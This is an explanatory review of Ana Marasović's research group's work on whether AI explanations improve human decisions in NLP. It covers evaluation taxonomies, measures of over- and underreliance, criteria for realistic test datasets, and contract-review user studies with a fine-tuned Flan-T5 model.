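# Ana Marasović's research on whether AI explanations improve human decisions

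## What earlier studies of AI explanations measured, and what they left unsettled (to 2023)

Ana Marasović is a computer scientist at the University of Utah who works on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. According to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), she started there in July 2022 after three years at the Allen Institute for AI. She leads a research group called ANANAS, which studies, among other things, whether explanations help people decide when to use a model's prediction.

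In this work, an explanation is information that a system shows with a single prediction to reveal why the model made it. The most common kind for text is input highlights, which mark the words that a scoring method rates as most important to the prediction. Other systems show similar cases from the training data, or write out a sentence or two of reasoning. Highlights can't mark a reason that doesn't appear in the input. Marasović's slides *Explanation Selection Through The Lens of Free-Text and Contrastive Explanations* illustrate this with a photograph of one person showing another a picture. The model predicts that the second person will say how cute the children are. The reason is politeness, which doesn't correspond to any part of the photograph.

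The argument for explanations is that they can help people decide when to accept a model's answer. If the model is right for good reasons, seeing those reasons should stop people from rejecting the answer. If it is wrong, its reasoning may look illogical or clash with something the person knows. In the workshop paper *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision-Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and Marasović (2023) called the evidence on whether this happens with text models "not only inconsistent but also scarce".

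### Three kinds of test

Part of the scarcity comes from how researchers test explanations. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in the full paper of the same name, *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, use a taxonomy that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed in 2017:

- A proxy evaluation involves no people. The researcher computes some property of the explanation, such as the share of the input that it marks as important.
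- A human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. In NLP this is often simulation: the participant looks at the input and the explanation and guesses what the model will predict.
- An application-grounded evaluation has people do a realistic task that someone has reason to do, with the model's help.

NLP researchers mostly stayed with proxy evaluations. They wanted working methods before they spent money on participants, and text is hard to explain. A loan model may use a person's age and income, while a language model turns each word into a long vector of numbers that means nothing to a reader. The 2026 conference paper *Explanations are a Means to an End* still describes it as common practice to evaluate explanations by proxy properties that are weakly tied to their purpose. Whether an explanation is faithful to the model, meaning that it accurately describes how the model reached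 its prediction, is a separate question from whether it is useful to a person.

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) examined whether the tests that are easier to run predict the results of the more demanding ones, in which case the choice between them would matter little. They showed people 24 photographs of plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its judgments with either four photographs of plates it classed as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

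In one experiment, 183 participants did a simulation task, in which they knew the true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. The paper's title calls this a "proxy task", but in the taxonomy above it is closer to a human-grounded one. In the other experiment, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves, and most could see the AI's recommendation while doing so.

Preferences reversed between the tasks, with 62% of people preferring the AI that showed similar plates in the simulation task and 63% preferring the one that listed ingredients in the decision task. In the simulation task, people guessed correctly 64% of the time with both kinds of explanation. But when they made their own decisions and the AI was wrong, they got the right answer 63% of the time with similar plates and only 48% with ingredient lists, so they were worse at catching errors with the explanation they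 preferred. A researcher who had run only the simulation task would have missed this difference and misjudged which explanation people preferred when making decisions.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that this happens because people tend to avoid thinking more than they need to, and they can skim or ignore an explanation when making a decision but must study it to do a simulation task. Consistent with this, when 11 people in a small follow-up did the decision task while talking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the simulation task. The groups in the decision experiment were small (only 19 people saw recommendations without explanations), but the team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

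### Counting good and bad reliance

The decision experiment also shows why overall accuracy is hard to interpret. People scored 46% alone, 68% with the AI's recommendations and 74% with explanations added, but the AI alone scored 75%. The gain from explanations could mean that they helped people judge the recommendations, or that they persuaded people to follow them.

Researchers distinguish overreliance, which is accepting a model's prediction when it is wrong, from underreliance, which is rejecting a prediction when it is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct predictions and rejecting wrong ones. Researchers usually take a rise in the average rate of appropriate reliance as evidence that an explanation is useful.

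Suppose a model makes 20 predictions, of which 16 are right. A user sees the predictions first without explanations, then again with explanations. The last column shows the results for someone who accepts every prediction without reading it.

| | No explanation | With explanation | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted (of 16) | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Wrong predictions rejected (of 4) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
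| Appropriate reliance (of 20) | 13 (65%) | 15 (75%) | 16 (80%) |

With explanations, average accuracy rises by ten points, but the user still catches only one in four of the model's errors. All of the gain comes from accepting the model's answers more often. A person who accepts every answer without paying attention scores highest, because the model is usually right. Average accuracy alone doesn't show whether users are judging answers better or just accepting more of them, so a study has to report separately how often they accept wrong answers and how often they reject right ones.

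Even the separate rates have a confounder. Researchers usually show people the prediction, ask for a final decision, and count overreliance whenever the person and the model agree on a wrong answer. But some of those people would have given the same wrong answer without the model. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) proposed a two-step measure, described by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in which participants first answer unaided, then see the model's prediction and answer again. The measure has two parts. One is how often a person who was wrong switches after seeing a correct prediction, and the other is how often a person who was right keeps their answer after seeing a wrong one. In the example, suppose the user's first answer was right on two of the model's four errors, and the user kept that answer on one of them. The score for resisting bad advice is then one in two. The other two errors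 are not counted, because the user was wrong before seeing the model's prediction.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, question the standard definition of appropriate reliance, which grades each decision by an outcome the user cannot know at the time. They distinguish this "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on expected performance. Under the strategy-graded definition, it is reasonable to accept the model's predictions if it is better than the person at the task, even though some will be wrong, and to reject them if it is worse, even though some will be right. The person in the last column therefore behaved sensibly if their unaided accuracy would have been 60%, but by the standard definition they overrelied every time the model was wrong. Both descriptions seem fair for an average like 80% reached by agreeing with the model, but they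 lead to different verdicts on an explanation that merely makes people more compliant, so researchers have to choose between them before starting a study.

### Trust requires risk

Many studies skip the counting and ask people how much they trust the model. Marasović had worked on what such answers mean before she moved to Utah. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020; it appeared at a conference in 2021) starts from a definition in sociology, in which one person trusts another by believing that the other will act in their interest and by accepting vulnerability to what the other does. The paper adapts this definition to a person H, an AI model M and a "contract" C, which is a specific behaviour that H expects, such as correct answers or equal treatment of different groups. H trusts M with respect to C if H believes that M can uphold C and accepts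 vulnerability to M's actions. If H perceives no risk, there is no trust. For example, a loan officer who uses an AI credit score can trust it, because a wrong score may lead to a default that the officer wants to avoid.

People can also trust a model for bad reasons. Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted only if the model's capability causes it, so that making the model better or worse would change how much people trust it. Trust that comes from a polished interface is unwarranted, even if the model is good. This suggests an experiment in which researchers measure trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

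They also rethink what it means to trust a model to be correct, arguing that users need a way to tell the cases it handles well from those it handles badly. For example, a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no question does no better than chance. If an explanation shows that it does well on one kind of case and badly on another, a user can rely on it selectively, even though its accuracy hasn't changed.

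By this definition, asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, where they already know the answer and nothing bad can happen, measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. Jacovi and colleagues sorted the seven datasets of ERASER, a standard benchmark for explanations in NLP, by reading effort and by the seriousness of a mistake, and only two or three had enough of both. This was an early version of the dataset criteria that the Utah group later drew up. The food experiment has the same weakness. Its participants reported more trust when they saw explanations (3.56 against 3.17 on a five-point scale), but they were crowd workers paid $5, with little to lose if they misjudged the fat in a plate of food. Marasović still considers risk important, and says in the Scientific Computing and Imaging Institute's profile of her that she favours simulations "where risks are evident, and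 accountability is promoted".

### Eight studies, split down the middle

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues list eight earlier application-grounded studies of explanations for text. They count four in which explanations helped: Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), Feng and Boyd-Graber's *What can AI do for me* (2018), González and colleagues (2021), and Schemmer and colleagues (2023). Explanations did not help in the other four, by Bansal and colleagues (2021), Joshi and colleagues (2023), Mozannar and colleagues (2023), and Si and colleagues (2024).

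| Study | Model | Explanation | Measure | Baseline | Helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan | Linear word-count classifier | Highlights; similar training examples | Team accuracy | Model's overall accuracy | Yes |
| Feng and Boyd-Graber | Text-search system | Evidence passages | Regression on player accuracy | Similarity score | Yes |
| González | Neural passage retriever | Evidence passages | Right and wrong answers accepted | Calibrated confidence | Yes |
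| Schemmer | Linear classifier | Highlights | Two-step switching | None | Yes |
| Bansal | RoBERTa | Highlights; human-written reasons | Team accuracy | Calibrated confidence | No |
| Joshi | T5 models; an early GPT-3 model | Written reasons | Wrong answers corrected | None | No |
| Mozannar | Flan-T5 | Written reasons | Team accuracy; time | None | No |
| Si | ChatGPT with a retriever | Written reasons; retrieved passages | Team accuracy; time | None | No |

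The four positive and four negative studies differ in nearly every respect, so the equal count doesn't mean the evidence is evenly balanced. All four negative studies tested written reasons and none of the positive ones did, so the kind of explanation may matter, but the models and tasks also differed.

The baseline column is the most informative. A confidence score is the model's own estimate, from 0 to 100, of how likely its prediction is to be right, and it is calibrated if predictions with a score of 80 are right about 80% of the time. The score is easy to produce and takes a second to read, so an explanation should help people more than the score does. Only Bansal and González compared explanations with calibrated scores. Fok and Weld point out that in Bansal's study, people and the model together outperformed either alone (complementary performance), but they also did so when people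 saw confidence scores without explanations.

Lai and Tan's study shows the problem with a weaker comparison. Participants had to spot fake hotel reviews, a task on which people do no better than chance, with help from a model that was 87% accurate. Highlights without the model's prediction helped slightly. The prediction alone raised accuracy by about 21% relative to no help, and the prediction plus a statement of the model's accuracy raised it by about 46%. Adding highlights to the prediction worked about as well as adding the accuracy statement, so the highlights may have been no more useful than a statement that the model is good. People did follow correct predictions more often than wrong ones. But adding an accuracy statement made them follow the model more even when the stated accuracy was low, so they may not have weighed its predictions carefully.

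Feng and Boyd-Graber used a more natural task, the trivia game Quizbowl. Players hear a question word by word and gain by answering early, but lose points if they are wrong. The study tested every combination of three kinds of computer help: guesses with scores, highlighted words in the question, and passages of evidence. The analysis covered 30 enthusiasts and 30 novices recruited online. Both groups benefited, the enthusiasts most from highlights and the novices most from evidence. With help, the novices answered about as early as the enthusiasts but less accurately, because they were worse at telling good suggestions from bad. The novices therefore relied too much on the computer, even though its help benefited them on average.

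It is also unclear what counts as an explanation. The Utah review lists two of the four positive results, Feng and Boyd-Graber's and González's, as using manually extracted evidence. If a person picked the passage independently of the model, it cannot show why the model made its prediction. This objection applies to González's study but does not seem to apply to Feng and Boyd-Graber's, since they describe a system that retrieved its evidence automatically. Manually picked evidence may still help, perhaps because it lets people check the answer, which is what Fok and Weld think useful explanations do.

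Even with that correction, none of the four positive results shows an explanation drawn from the model outperforming a calibrated confidence score. The negative results are stronger in one way, since three of them found no benefit even when explanations didn't have to outperform such a score. But they cover a handful of tasks, and almost all of the earlier NLP studies tested laypeople rather than the people who would use a model to read contracts or medical papers.

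AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice* (2023) reported that popular, general-purpose explanation methods had not improved people's performance on the real uses that motivated them, and concluded that existing methods are not useful for decision-making. But Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues thought the evidence for text was too thin and uneven to show whether explanations are useful. They asked for more studies under a stricter common protocol, with realistic tasks and a confidence score as the baseline.

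## The requirements for a sound test (2023 to 2024)

The stricter protocol began as a set of guidelines that Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues drew from their review of earlier work. They presented it in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The full paper followed in November 2024, with two more authors, and added experiments. The group retrained a language model on the datasets it recommended and ran two studies of contract review. The guidelines cover how to choose a task and how to run the session.

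### Five criteria for a task

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues want a dataset to meet five criteria:

1. The task has a real application, so that someone wants the model's outputs and will act on them.
2. The inputs are realistic, meaning that a model in actual use would have access to them.
3. The task takes people notable effort, or they are bad at it.
4. Something undesirable can happen when people do the task with a model, though it need not.
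5. The model is good enough to be worth consulting but not so good that it can work without oversight.

The first three, together with a suitable model, are enough for a study of reliance. Studies of trust also need the fourth, because trust requires risk under the definition Marasović had helped write earlier. The group recommends riskier tasks for all studies, since misplaced reliance does more harm in them.

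CommonsenseQA fails the first criterion. One of its questions is what a waiter will do at the end of your meal, which people don't need a model to answer. PubHealth fails the second. People do want to know whether a health claim is true, but the input includes a professional fact-checker's report on the claim, which a new claim would not have yet. A set of laptop reviews fails the third. The reviews average 15 words, so a shopper can see at a glance whether one is positive and doesn't come to rely on the model.

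### From 53 datasets to four

The group applied the criteria to 53 datasets from a website that collects data for research on explanations in NLP. Thirty had an application and realistic inputs, and 17 of those were also laborious or hard for people. Of those 17, six carried more than benign risk. Two of the six contained faulty text, which left four.

The group used input length to estimate how much effort a task takes. It counted a task as easy if its inputs averaged 272 words or fewer, about a minute's reading, unless people did the task badly. The fake hotel reviews in Lai and Tan's study average 146 words, but the task passes because people spot the fakes only 53% to 62% of the time. It fails the next step because the main risk to a user is a disappointing hotel.

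The two faulty datasets, LIAR-RAW and RAWFC, are for checking public claims against news reports, blogs and comments. One author read 100 random items from LIAR-RAW and found 38 acceptable. Sentences broke off or repeated themselves, and "be" had apparently replaced every form of the verb "to be". RAWFC had similar problems.

A third fact-checking dataset, UKPSnopes, has the same flaw as PubHealth, since its inputs are reports from the fact-checking site Snopes. The group tried to fix this by replacing the reports with the articles they link to. A model reached an F1 score of 74.1 with the reports, 29.2 with the linked articles, and 20.9 when it had to search for articles itself. (F1 runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision, the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives it finds.) The articles evidently lacked the information needed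 to check the claims.

The group rates none of the eight earlier studies' datasets above low risk. Three of the four studies that found no benefit used, at least in part, questions that the group considers to have no real application: law-school entrance questions (Bansal), school science questions (Joshi) and the general exam benchmark MMLU (Mozannar). The review still counts these studies as application-grounded, which seems generous. People with no use for an answer may have little reason to study an explanation of it, so I read those negative results as weaker evidence about real work than the label suggests.

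### A model worth working with

The fifth criterion depends on the model as well as the data, so whether a dataset meets it can change when a better model appears. To check this criterion, the group took Flan-T5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on examples from each of the four recommended datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Average input | Earlier F1 | Flan-T5-3B F1 | People |
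|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContractNLI | Judge whether a statement follows from, contradicts or is absent from a non-disclosure agreement | 1,644 words | 59.6 | 84.1 | Not reported |
| SciFact-Open | Find research abstracts and judge whether they support or refute a claim | 1,883 words | 52.4 | 75.2 | 89.1 F1 |
| Indian Legal Documents Corpus | Predict whether India's Supreme Court will accept a petition | 3,731 words | 76.5 | 78.0 | 94% accuracy |
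| EvidenceInference v2, with retrieval | Find medical papers and judge whether one treatment changes an outcome relative to another | 3,638 words | None | 48.5 | Not reported |

On SciFact-Open and the Indian cases, people do clearly better than the model, so people working with the model could plausibly beat the model alone. The human score for SciFact-Open is somewhat inflated because it comes from a version in which people received the relevant abstracts.

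EvidenceInference does not yet meet the requirements. The original task gives the model the right paper, which is unrealistic, so the group made the system search for it. The search found the right paper for only 3% of queries. When the group supplied the paper, the model's F1 was about 89, so the weak point is the search.

The ContractNLI scores average two of the three classes, "follows" and "contradicts". The group takes the 24.5-point rise as a sign that teaming people with models on this task had only just begun to make sense. But the rise is probably overstated. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026), in *Breaking Bureaucracy*, reran the original model and describe a benchmark metric that averages F1 first over documents and then over labels. The Utah group may have computed F1 more simply. Accuracy is easier to compare, and it rose only from 87.5% for the original model to 88.7% for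 Flan-T5-3B, which got 237 of 2,091 test items wrong, so by that measure the older model was already worth consulting.

ContractNLI still meets the fifth criterion, because newer models haven't made it too easy. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems the same 2,091 items without training them on the task. The top three were Gemini 3.1 Pro with 83.2%, Claude Sonnet 5 with 82.4% and GPT-6 Astra with 81.8%. The best open-weight model in the main comparison by Baratov and colleagues, Gemma-4 26B, reached 81.2%, and the best score in *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) was 77.5%. All of these scores are lower than that of the small model the Utah group fine-tuned in 2024. The group also advises against using a model with room for improvement when a better one is affordable, and for this task the better one may still be a small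 fine-tuned model.

But the general models' scores are suspiciously close together. GPT-6 Astra cost about 68 times as much per contract as Gemini 3.5 Flash and scored slightly lower (81.8% against 82.5%). This may be because the reference answers follow conventions for choosing between "contradicts" and "not mentioned", which a fine-tuned model can learn from examples but other models have to guess. If so, some of the "errors" that participants in a study are supposed to catch are defensible answers.

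The verdicts above on the other three datasets are based on Flan-T5-3B, so a researcher would need to test a current model before using them. The verdict on EvidenceInference could change most, because a good enough search would bring it into range and might bring it close to the upper limit.

### Running the session

In the group's design, participants can look at the model's prediction and confidence score before giving a first answer. They then see the explanation and answer again. Comparing the two answers separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, but people may also change their minds because they get a second look. Ruling that out would require a control group that answers twice without an explanation.

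The confidence score serves as the baseline, but the comparison is demanding only if the score helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Baratov and colleagues tested whether models assigned lower probabilities to their labels when those labels were wrong. Only two of ten models did so reliably for all three labels, and Gemma-4 26B, the most accurate, was not one of them. A study with a current model may need another way to estimate confidence.

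Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues also use three cognitive forcing functions, which are design features that make people think before they see or accept AI advice. The prediction stays hidden unless the participant asks for it. The button that reveals it appears only after a delay, which varies so that participants can't wait out a fixed time. Participants also can't move on within the first 90 seconds.

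Other parts of the design try to make the questionnaire feel more like a job. Participants play a paralegal at a corporate law firm. They can answer "I don't know", because an unsure paralegal might decline to decide, and forcing an answer would make overreliance look more common than it is. To keep participants from overusing this option, the group shows them an invented record of "their" past mistakes. In some cases the group also tells them that they have declined to decide too often and that their supervisor has complained.

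After each decision, participants read about its consequences for the client, such as a lawsuit for breach of contract. People who decide for others usually get some feedback, which affects what they do next. GPT-4 helped write the 153 messages, one for every combination of the dataset's 17 statements, three possible correct answers and three possible participant answers.

These measures only simulate real stakes. The fourth criterion selects tasks where mistakes would cause harm in actual use, but a participant who misjudges a contract in the study harms no client. Roles and feedback may make participants more careful, but can't make them vulnerable in the way the definition of trust requires.

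As an attention check, participants must correctly answer a multiple-choice question about the contract before judging a statement. After even some people with legal backgrounds behaved suspiciously in early trials, the group added a qualifying exam, which about 74% passed.

The recommended tasks need experts. For example, one SciFact-Open claim concerns red blood cell counts and severe anaemia in people with an inherited blood disorder, and few laypeople could judge it. But experts with enough time may not need a model. In a pilot, five people with legal backgrounds each judged one short contract and one long one. All five were right on the short contract and four on the long one. From this tiny sample and the 94% for experts on the Indian cases, the group concluded that a model could help mainly by saving time, so the study needs a time limit.

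Participants had seven minutes per statement, after up to three minutes for the attention check. An average contract takes about six minutes to read at the reading speed used to set the 272-word threshold, so most participants could read the whole text. A shorter limit would have given the model more chance to be useful.

### Why two answers and not three

The group considered asking participants to answer three times: unaided, after seeing the model's prediction, and after seeing the explanation. This would extend the two-step measure by Schemmer and colleagues. Suppose a paralegal correctly thinks that a statement contradicts the contract, switches when the model wrongly predicts that it follows, and keeps the wrong answer after seeing highlights. The three answers would show that the prediction misled her and the highlights didn't correct the mistake. With only the last two answers, researchers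 would see that she agreed with the model both times, but not whether she would have made the same mistake without it.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues chose two answers per contract because three are a burden, and because they expected people to be less willing to change their minds by the third. They don't report testing this expectation. The choice makes sense for studying the explanation alone, but it brings back the confounder that the two-step measure was meant to remove. The first answers are also a mixture, since some participants will have looked at the prediction and others won't have.

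### How firm the criteria are

The group acknowledges that length is a rough measure of effort. A short mathematics problem can be hard, and a keyword search may answer a question about a long document. Participants in the group's own study could search the contract, so someone judging a statement about copies of confidential information could search for "copy" and read one paragraph.

The group also judged severity subjectively, and when unsure it chose the higher risk rating to avoid unfairly excluding a dataset. It based likelihood of harm mostly on model performance. ContractNLI got a "high" likelihood because the original model had an F1 of 35.7 on contradictions, though the two-stage averaging may have lowered that score. Its severity rating is also high, so it would probably stay on the list. Still, a dataset's risk falls as models improve, so the fourth criterion needs rechecking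 as often as the fifth.

### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

A more formal approach is to put a number on what an explanation could add. *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, starts from a specified decision: the possible actions, the possible true states of the world, and a utility for each pairing of the two. Let R(V) be the average utility of an ideal decision-maker who sees information V, knows how it relates to the true state, and always picks the best action. The framework then defines three values:

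- The theoretical value is R(input) − R(nothing), the most anyone could gain by using the information in the case.
- The human-complementary value is R(input) − R(human decisions), the part of that gain that people's decisions without the explanation don't already capture.
- The behavioural value is the change in people's actual average utility when they get the explanation.

On ContractNLI, someone who never reads the contracts can get 46% of the items right by answering "follows" every time. If each correct answer is worth one point of utility and the contracts settle every question, the theoretical value is 54 percentage points. If people get 80% right without explanations, the complementary value is at most 20 points. An explanation that raises their accuracy to 84% then has a behavioural value of 4 points, which is at least a fifth of the complementary value.

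The first two formulas don't include the explanation. A system computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so it contains nothing that an ideal reader of the input couldn't work out. It can only help people who miss something in the input or use it badly. The Utah group imposed time limits for the same reason, but here a researcher can estimate the room for improvement before testing any explanation by running a pilot without one.

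The framework also makes the severity of errors more explicit. A researcher can weight a missed contradiction ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and readers can dispute that number. If nobody knows the right weights, the researcher can compute the worst case over many possible utilities. But the calculation doesn't show whether anyone needs the decision made, so it can't replace the first two criteria. The framework is also harder to apply to text. Nearly every document is unique, so an ideal decision-maker could memorize the answers unless the method groups similar documents. If long contracts differ in only one clause, the grouping could lose the difference that matters.

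Guo, Ustun and Hullman tried the framework on two earlier text studies. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review task, people alone captured little of the available information, and highlights raised their accuracy by 10 points. But highlighting random words raised it by 7 points, and the confidence intervals overlap, so much of the gain may not have depended on which words the method highlighted. In Bansal's study of product reviews, the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and their measured effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. *Explanations are a Means to an End* concludes that the framework would have predicted this failure, though the analysis came years after Bansal's results and the framework has yet to predict the results of a new study.

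## The first contract study: explanations when people make every decision (2024)

In the first of the two contract studies, people made every decision with advice from the fine-tuned Flan-T5-3B. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues used the ContractNLI task, in which people decide whether a statement follows from a non-disclosure agreement, contradicts it or isn't mentioned in it.

The participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid research, and earned $12.45 an hour. They had a degree in administration and law, worked in legal functions and spoke fluent English, which doesn't make them specialists in contracts. There were 35 to 40 in each of five conditions. Each judged up to six statements, with seven minutes for each, and the group collected 1,108 judgments in all. The conditions were:

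1. **Prediction.** After a delay, participants could ask to see the model's prediction and confidence score.
2. **Role.** This added the paralegal role, the invented record of past mistakes and the "I don't know" option.
3. **Feedback.** This added a message about the consequences of each decision.
4. **Highlights.** Participants had everything in the feedback condition, but they answered once, saw input highlights and answered again before the feedback arrived.
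5. **Training examples.** This was the same as the highlights condition, with influential training examples as the explanation.

### How the group made the explanations

The highlights come from a method called Input×Gradient. A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. For each number, the method calculates how quickly the model's score for its prediction would change as that number changed. It multiplies this rate by the number and combines the results into one importance score per token.

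The group kept the top 5%, 10% or 20% of scores, set the rest to zero and averaged the remaining scores within each word. Participants saw the contract with the important words highlighted, in stronger colour for higher scores, and could collapse sections without highlights. The 5% setting highlights very roughly 80 words in a contract of average length.

Influential training examples are the training cases estimated to have most affected a given prediction. The group found them with EK-FAC, which approximates how much a prediction would shift if one training case had counted for slightly more. Retraining the model without each case in turn would be more direct, but would take thousands of training runs.

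The group had to shorten long contracts because its hardware could handle only about 4,200 tokens and some contracts have 8,000. Definitions tend to come early in a contract and termination clauses late, so cutting either end could remove the relevant passage. The group therefore calculated the influence scores twice, cutting a different end each time, and averaged them. Participants saw the three highest-scoring cases with their correct labels. These cases were highlighted so that participants didn't have to read three more contracts in full.

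### People with the model did worse than the model

| Condition | Model's F1 minus team's F1 | People right when model right | People right when model wrong | Predictions revealed, of 6 | People's confidence | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 17.0 | 76.0% | 28.1% | 3.8 | 3.8 | Not offered |
| Role | 18.5 | 77.3% | 14.3% | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.3% |
| Feedback | 10.7 | 84.2% | 26.9% | 3.6 | 3.6 | 1.7% |
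| Highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% | Not reported | 3.9 | 0.6% |
| Training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% | Not reported | 3.8 | 0.0% |

In every condition, people with AI help scored 9.6 to 18.5 F1 points below the model alone. They could have matched the model by accepting every prediction, but they asked to see the prediction for only a little over half of the contracts. The third column therefore doesn't measure reliance alone, because it includes many answers from people who hadn't seen the prediction. Participants' confidence in their answers stayed moderate to high even when they were wrong.

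The group aimed for equal numbers of the three labels. With that mix, the model should be right about 88% of the time, and people's overall accuracy, estimated from the table, is about 70% in the first two conditions, 77% with feedback and 78% with either explanation. Nearly all of the improvement came with the feedback, and the explanations added about one point.

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues report only one significance test for these results, a p-value of 0.03 for how often people in the feedback condition were right when the model was right. They don't name the condition they compared it with. With about 200 such cases per condition, a two-sided test of the feedback condition's 84.2% gives a p-value of roughly 0.08 against the role condition's 77.3% and roughly 0.04 against the first condition's 76.0%. Both calculations treat every answer as independent, although each person gave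 up to six, so the real uncertainty is larger. The group also ran the conditions one after another and recruited from a single list of qualified people, so some participants may have improved through practice. Feedback probably helped, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

The effect of highlights is much less certain. People's accuracy was higher with highlights than with feedback alone when the model was right (87.0% vs. 84.2%), but lower when it was wrong (14.8% vs. 26.9%). This looks like the added compliance in the earlier example of 20 predictions. But the model made only about 27 errors per condition. The accuracy figures for those errors fit 4 correct answers out of 27 with highlights and 7 out of 26 with feedback alone, a difference of three answers. A two-proportion test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.28. Some of the model's "errors" may also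 be disputed labels. The study therefore doesn't show that highlights cause overreliance, but it is too small to rule that out.

The confidence score was also a weaker baseline than the group intended. The group had calibrated it, but later found no correlation between the score and whether the model was right. A calibrated score can still be useless for catching errors. For example, if a model is right 88% of the time, a score of 88 on every case is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which cases are wrong. Participants had little to help them spot errors before they saw an explanation, so it should have been easier for the explanations to help.

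### Few people changed their answers

Because participants in the last two conditions answered twice, the group could count how many changed their minds after seeing an explanation:

| Model | First answer | Second answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 36 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 15 |
| Right | Right | Right | 308 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 5 |
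| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 3 |

The group presents these counts as the effects of highlights, but they probably combine both explanation conditions, because they total 378 and one condition had only about 220 judgments. Combining the conditions would make sense, since the training examples had highlights too. The first two rows also contain a small error. They add up to 47, while the paper gives 46 cases in which the model was right and the first answer was wrong.

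In 92% of these cases, the first and second answers were both right or both wrong. When the model was right, 11 people corrected a mistake after seeing the explanation and 15 abandoned a correct answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 36 who stayed wrong, 27 reported the same confidence as before, 4 were more confident and 5 were less confident. When the model was wrong, 3 of the 8 people who had started with the right answer abandoned it.

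The table leaves out cases where the model and the first answer were both wrong. Judging by the percentages in the main results, perhaps three people in those cases changed their wrong answer to the right one, which would offset those three losses.

Even the 11 corrections may not be due to the explanations. The explanation screens appear to have included the model's prediction and score, so participants who hadn't asked for the prediction earlier would have first seen it there. A second look at the contract could also have led participants to correct their answers. These counts are still better evidence than the comparison between conditions, because they measure changes by the same person on the same contract. They show no net benefit.

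### Does effort make the model unnecessary?

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues explain the result as a dilemma. To use a prediction well, an expert has to know enough about the contract to judge whether the prediction is right, which takes work. But an expert who has done that work already has an answer, so "more effort makes teaming with AI unnecessary". The model saves time only if the expert can move quickly from a first impression to a confident, correct decision. The researchers suspect that adding more information to the prediction won't make this possible.

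The study can't confirm this, because it has no condition in which people worked alone. The only unaided results come from the pilot, in which four of five people judged a long contract correctly. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%. Participants' first answers can't replace that condition, since those who hadn't looked at the prediction may have skipped it because the case was easy.

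So nobody knows whether the model helped these experts, hurt them or made no difference. The paper's abstract states that AI predictions don't let people speed up their work without compromising performance. Showing this would require comparing them with experts working alone under the same time limit.

The time data also fit the argument poorly. Participants took 212 seconds on average to review a statement, about half of the seven minutes allowed. Most could have worked longer, so the time limit doesn't explain why they did worse than the model. They may have been overconfident or unwilling to spend more effort on a contract that wasn't a real client's.

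The argument also has a gap, because a careful expert can still use a second opinion. Suppose an expert working alone is right 90% of the time, the model is right 88% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Both would be wrong on about 1% of contracts. The expert could answer first and reread only the contracts on which the model disagreed, about a fifth of them, and would have a chance to catch nearly all of their own mistakes. This takes longer than working alone, but it could be worthwhile if mistakes are expensive. In practice, the errors may well be related. When people and the model were both wrong in the study, they gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time, though some of those people may have copied the model's prediction.

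### When checking is cheaper than solving

The dilemma also assumes that checking an answer takes about as much work as finding it. Fok and Weld argue that this is true of most tasks, and that explanations help in the exceptions. In their main example, an AI marks a maze as solvable and draws the path. Following a path is much quicker than finding one, so a person can accept the good answers and solve the maze themselves only when the drawn path runs into a wall. Together they can then do better than either would alone, even if the AI is worse than the person on average.

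On this view, an explanation's faithfulness to the model hardly matters for a single decision. The explanation is useful only if the reader can check it, so an invented justification can help more than a faithful list of important words. Words marked in a product review, for example, may look reasonable when the prediction is wrong or odd when it is right.

Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier studies and credited explanations with complementary performance in only five, all of which they classified as allowing verification. But they had no independent measure of how easy each explanation was to check, and they classified the studies after the results were known, so their list fits past results well but doesn't test the theory.

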